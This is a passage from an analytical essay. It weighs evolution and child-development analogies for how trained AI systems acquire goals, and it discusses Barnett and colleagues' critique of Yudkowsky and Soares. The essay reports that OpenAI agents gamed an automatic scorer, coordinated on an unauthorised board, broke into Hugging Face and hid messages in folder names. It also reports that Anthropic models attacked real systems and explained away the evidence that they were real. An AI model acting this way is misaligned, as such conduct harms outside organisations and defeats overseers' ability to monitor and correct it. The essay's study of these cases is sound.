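In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how they had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and around 700 joined the attack. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, many of them believed that their assigned tasks were impossible, and their first aim was to get round the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' research into the scorer. They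 seem to have mainly wanted to understand how it worked.

These motives are a reconstruction. The investigators had a huge amount of text to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Anthropic has described four smaller incidents in which its own models got into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also been misaligned. They had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real, and had kept trying to finish the task when this could cause harm. When researchers edited the record of the worst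 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable.

The mistake in the set-up explains why real companies were affected, but not why the models behaved as they did. It is also unclear whether the models had learned the wrong goal or their training had rewarded the wrong thing. Anthropic found no sign of any aim beyond the assigned task, and no single cause in the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

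### Which comparison fits better?

The evolution comparison suggests that a trained system will care about things only loosely connected to its training objective. The development comparison suggests that it will care about whatever earned it reward, and that its upbringing will influence how it interprets that reward.

| Result | On the evolution comparison | On the development comparison |
|---|---|---|
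| A network runs past the coin | Expected, since running right was a proxy | Also expected, since running right always came before the reward |
| Agents break into a company to study a scorer | Surprising, since people do not pursue fitness like this | Expected if training rewarded high scores however the agents got them |
| The same reward teaches different lessons under different instructions | Selection has no counterpart to an instruction | Familiar from raising children |
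| Insecure code leads to praise for dictators | Not predicted | Not predicted |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the hardest case to reconcile with the evolution comparison. A person who cared about genetic fitness as much as these agents seemed to care about their score would commit crimes to have more descendants. Humans largely ignore genetic fitness, even though selection favoured it, whereas the agents went to extraordinary lengths for something very close to what reinforcement learning usually rewards.

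Pope advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions, and the reward-hacking studies show what can happen when somebody does. Byrnes expected an AI to learn to avoid getting caught before it learned to be honest. Both reasoned from human development, so a person can prefer that comparison and still expect serious trouble.

No one would have predicted emergent misalignment from either comparison. Its best explanations depend on a language model having learned to imitate millions of different people, which neither a species nor a child has done. This supports the critic who gave the example about wars. Experiments on language models have already produced findings about them that no amount of reasoning about human evolution would have.

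### Does the argument make predictions?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the harsher criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that evidence could refute. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company with a commercial stake in AI training. That stake gives readers a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists some evidence that AI systems have "alien drives". Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered users and encouraged their delusions, and one chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another. They think the list is better evidence for "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare.

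Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning can make anyone's kindness look suspicious. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

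The comparison with accepting biscuits from a colleague is less helpful than it seems. We trust a colleague partly because we have known many other people, whose brains work much like hers and who hardly ever poison anyone. Nobody has that sort of experience with a mind that gradient descent produced. The "human drives" theory is also no easier to refute than the one it replaces. People have done almost everything, from donating a kidney to a stranger to organising a genocide, so the theory fits both a benevolent chatbot and a murderous one.

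The charge is wrong about the more modest versions of the evolution argument, which imply that a network can learn a proxy for its training goal and keep pursuing it skilfully when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues tested this prediction, which could have failed, and confirmed it. Matthew Barnett, the essay's first author, had himself suggested the keys-and-chests experiment in 2019.

The claim that nearly any powerful AI will end in disaster allows for systems that are friendly until they become powerful. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives a 90% chance that today's chatbots would be mostly friendly, and an optimistic theory gives 99%. Someone who starts at 50% on each theory and finds that the chatbots are mostly friendly should move to 52% on the optimistic one. Friendly chatbots are then only slight evidence against the pessimistic theory, though different numbers would give a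 different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares did not commit to any such numbers in advance, and without them it is easy to feel vindicated by whatever happens. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the July attack "exactly what has been predicted", yet the example of human evolution would not suggest agents obsessed with their score.

A defender of the book thinks critics have mistaken the role of evolution in it. He reads evolution and the AI examples as together supporting only the claim that training affects a system's preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. The book also assumes that some faults are hard to find and correct, and on this point he says the odd behaviour of present models is enough to show that current methods don't work well. Another participant replied that the book is much less precise than this,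 and that he couldn't remember it discussing what happens when developers inspect a half-trained system and adjust the training.

The defender's version is easier to test, because researchers can measure how well developers find and correct faults. The results so far are mixed. Chen and colleagues' agents at least partly corrected all ten faults they worked on. But mixing in good examples hid the effects of insecure code without removing them, and Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly its models could behave in a faulty exercise.

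None of this evidence comes from a system as powerful as those the argument is about. Developers could switch off and retrain every model in these studies. Neither pessimists nor optimists can therefore cite a case that shows whether a powerful AI would turn on people if it had the chance.

Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is too strong for anyone to switch off easily but much too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can find problems and fix them. The July attack is an early example from the lower end of that range. During training runs in May, agents had begun to leave notes for one another in OpenAI's software store and had found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents were writing their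 messages in folder names.
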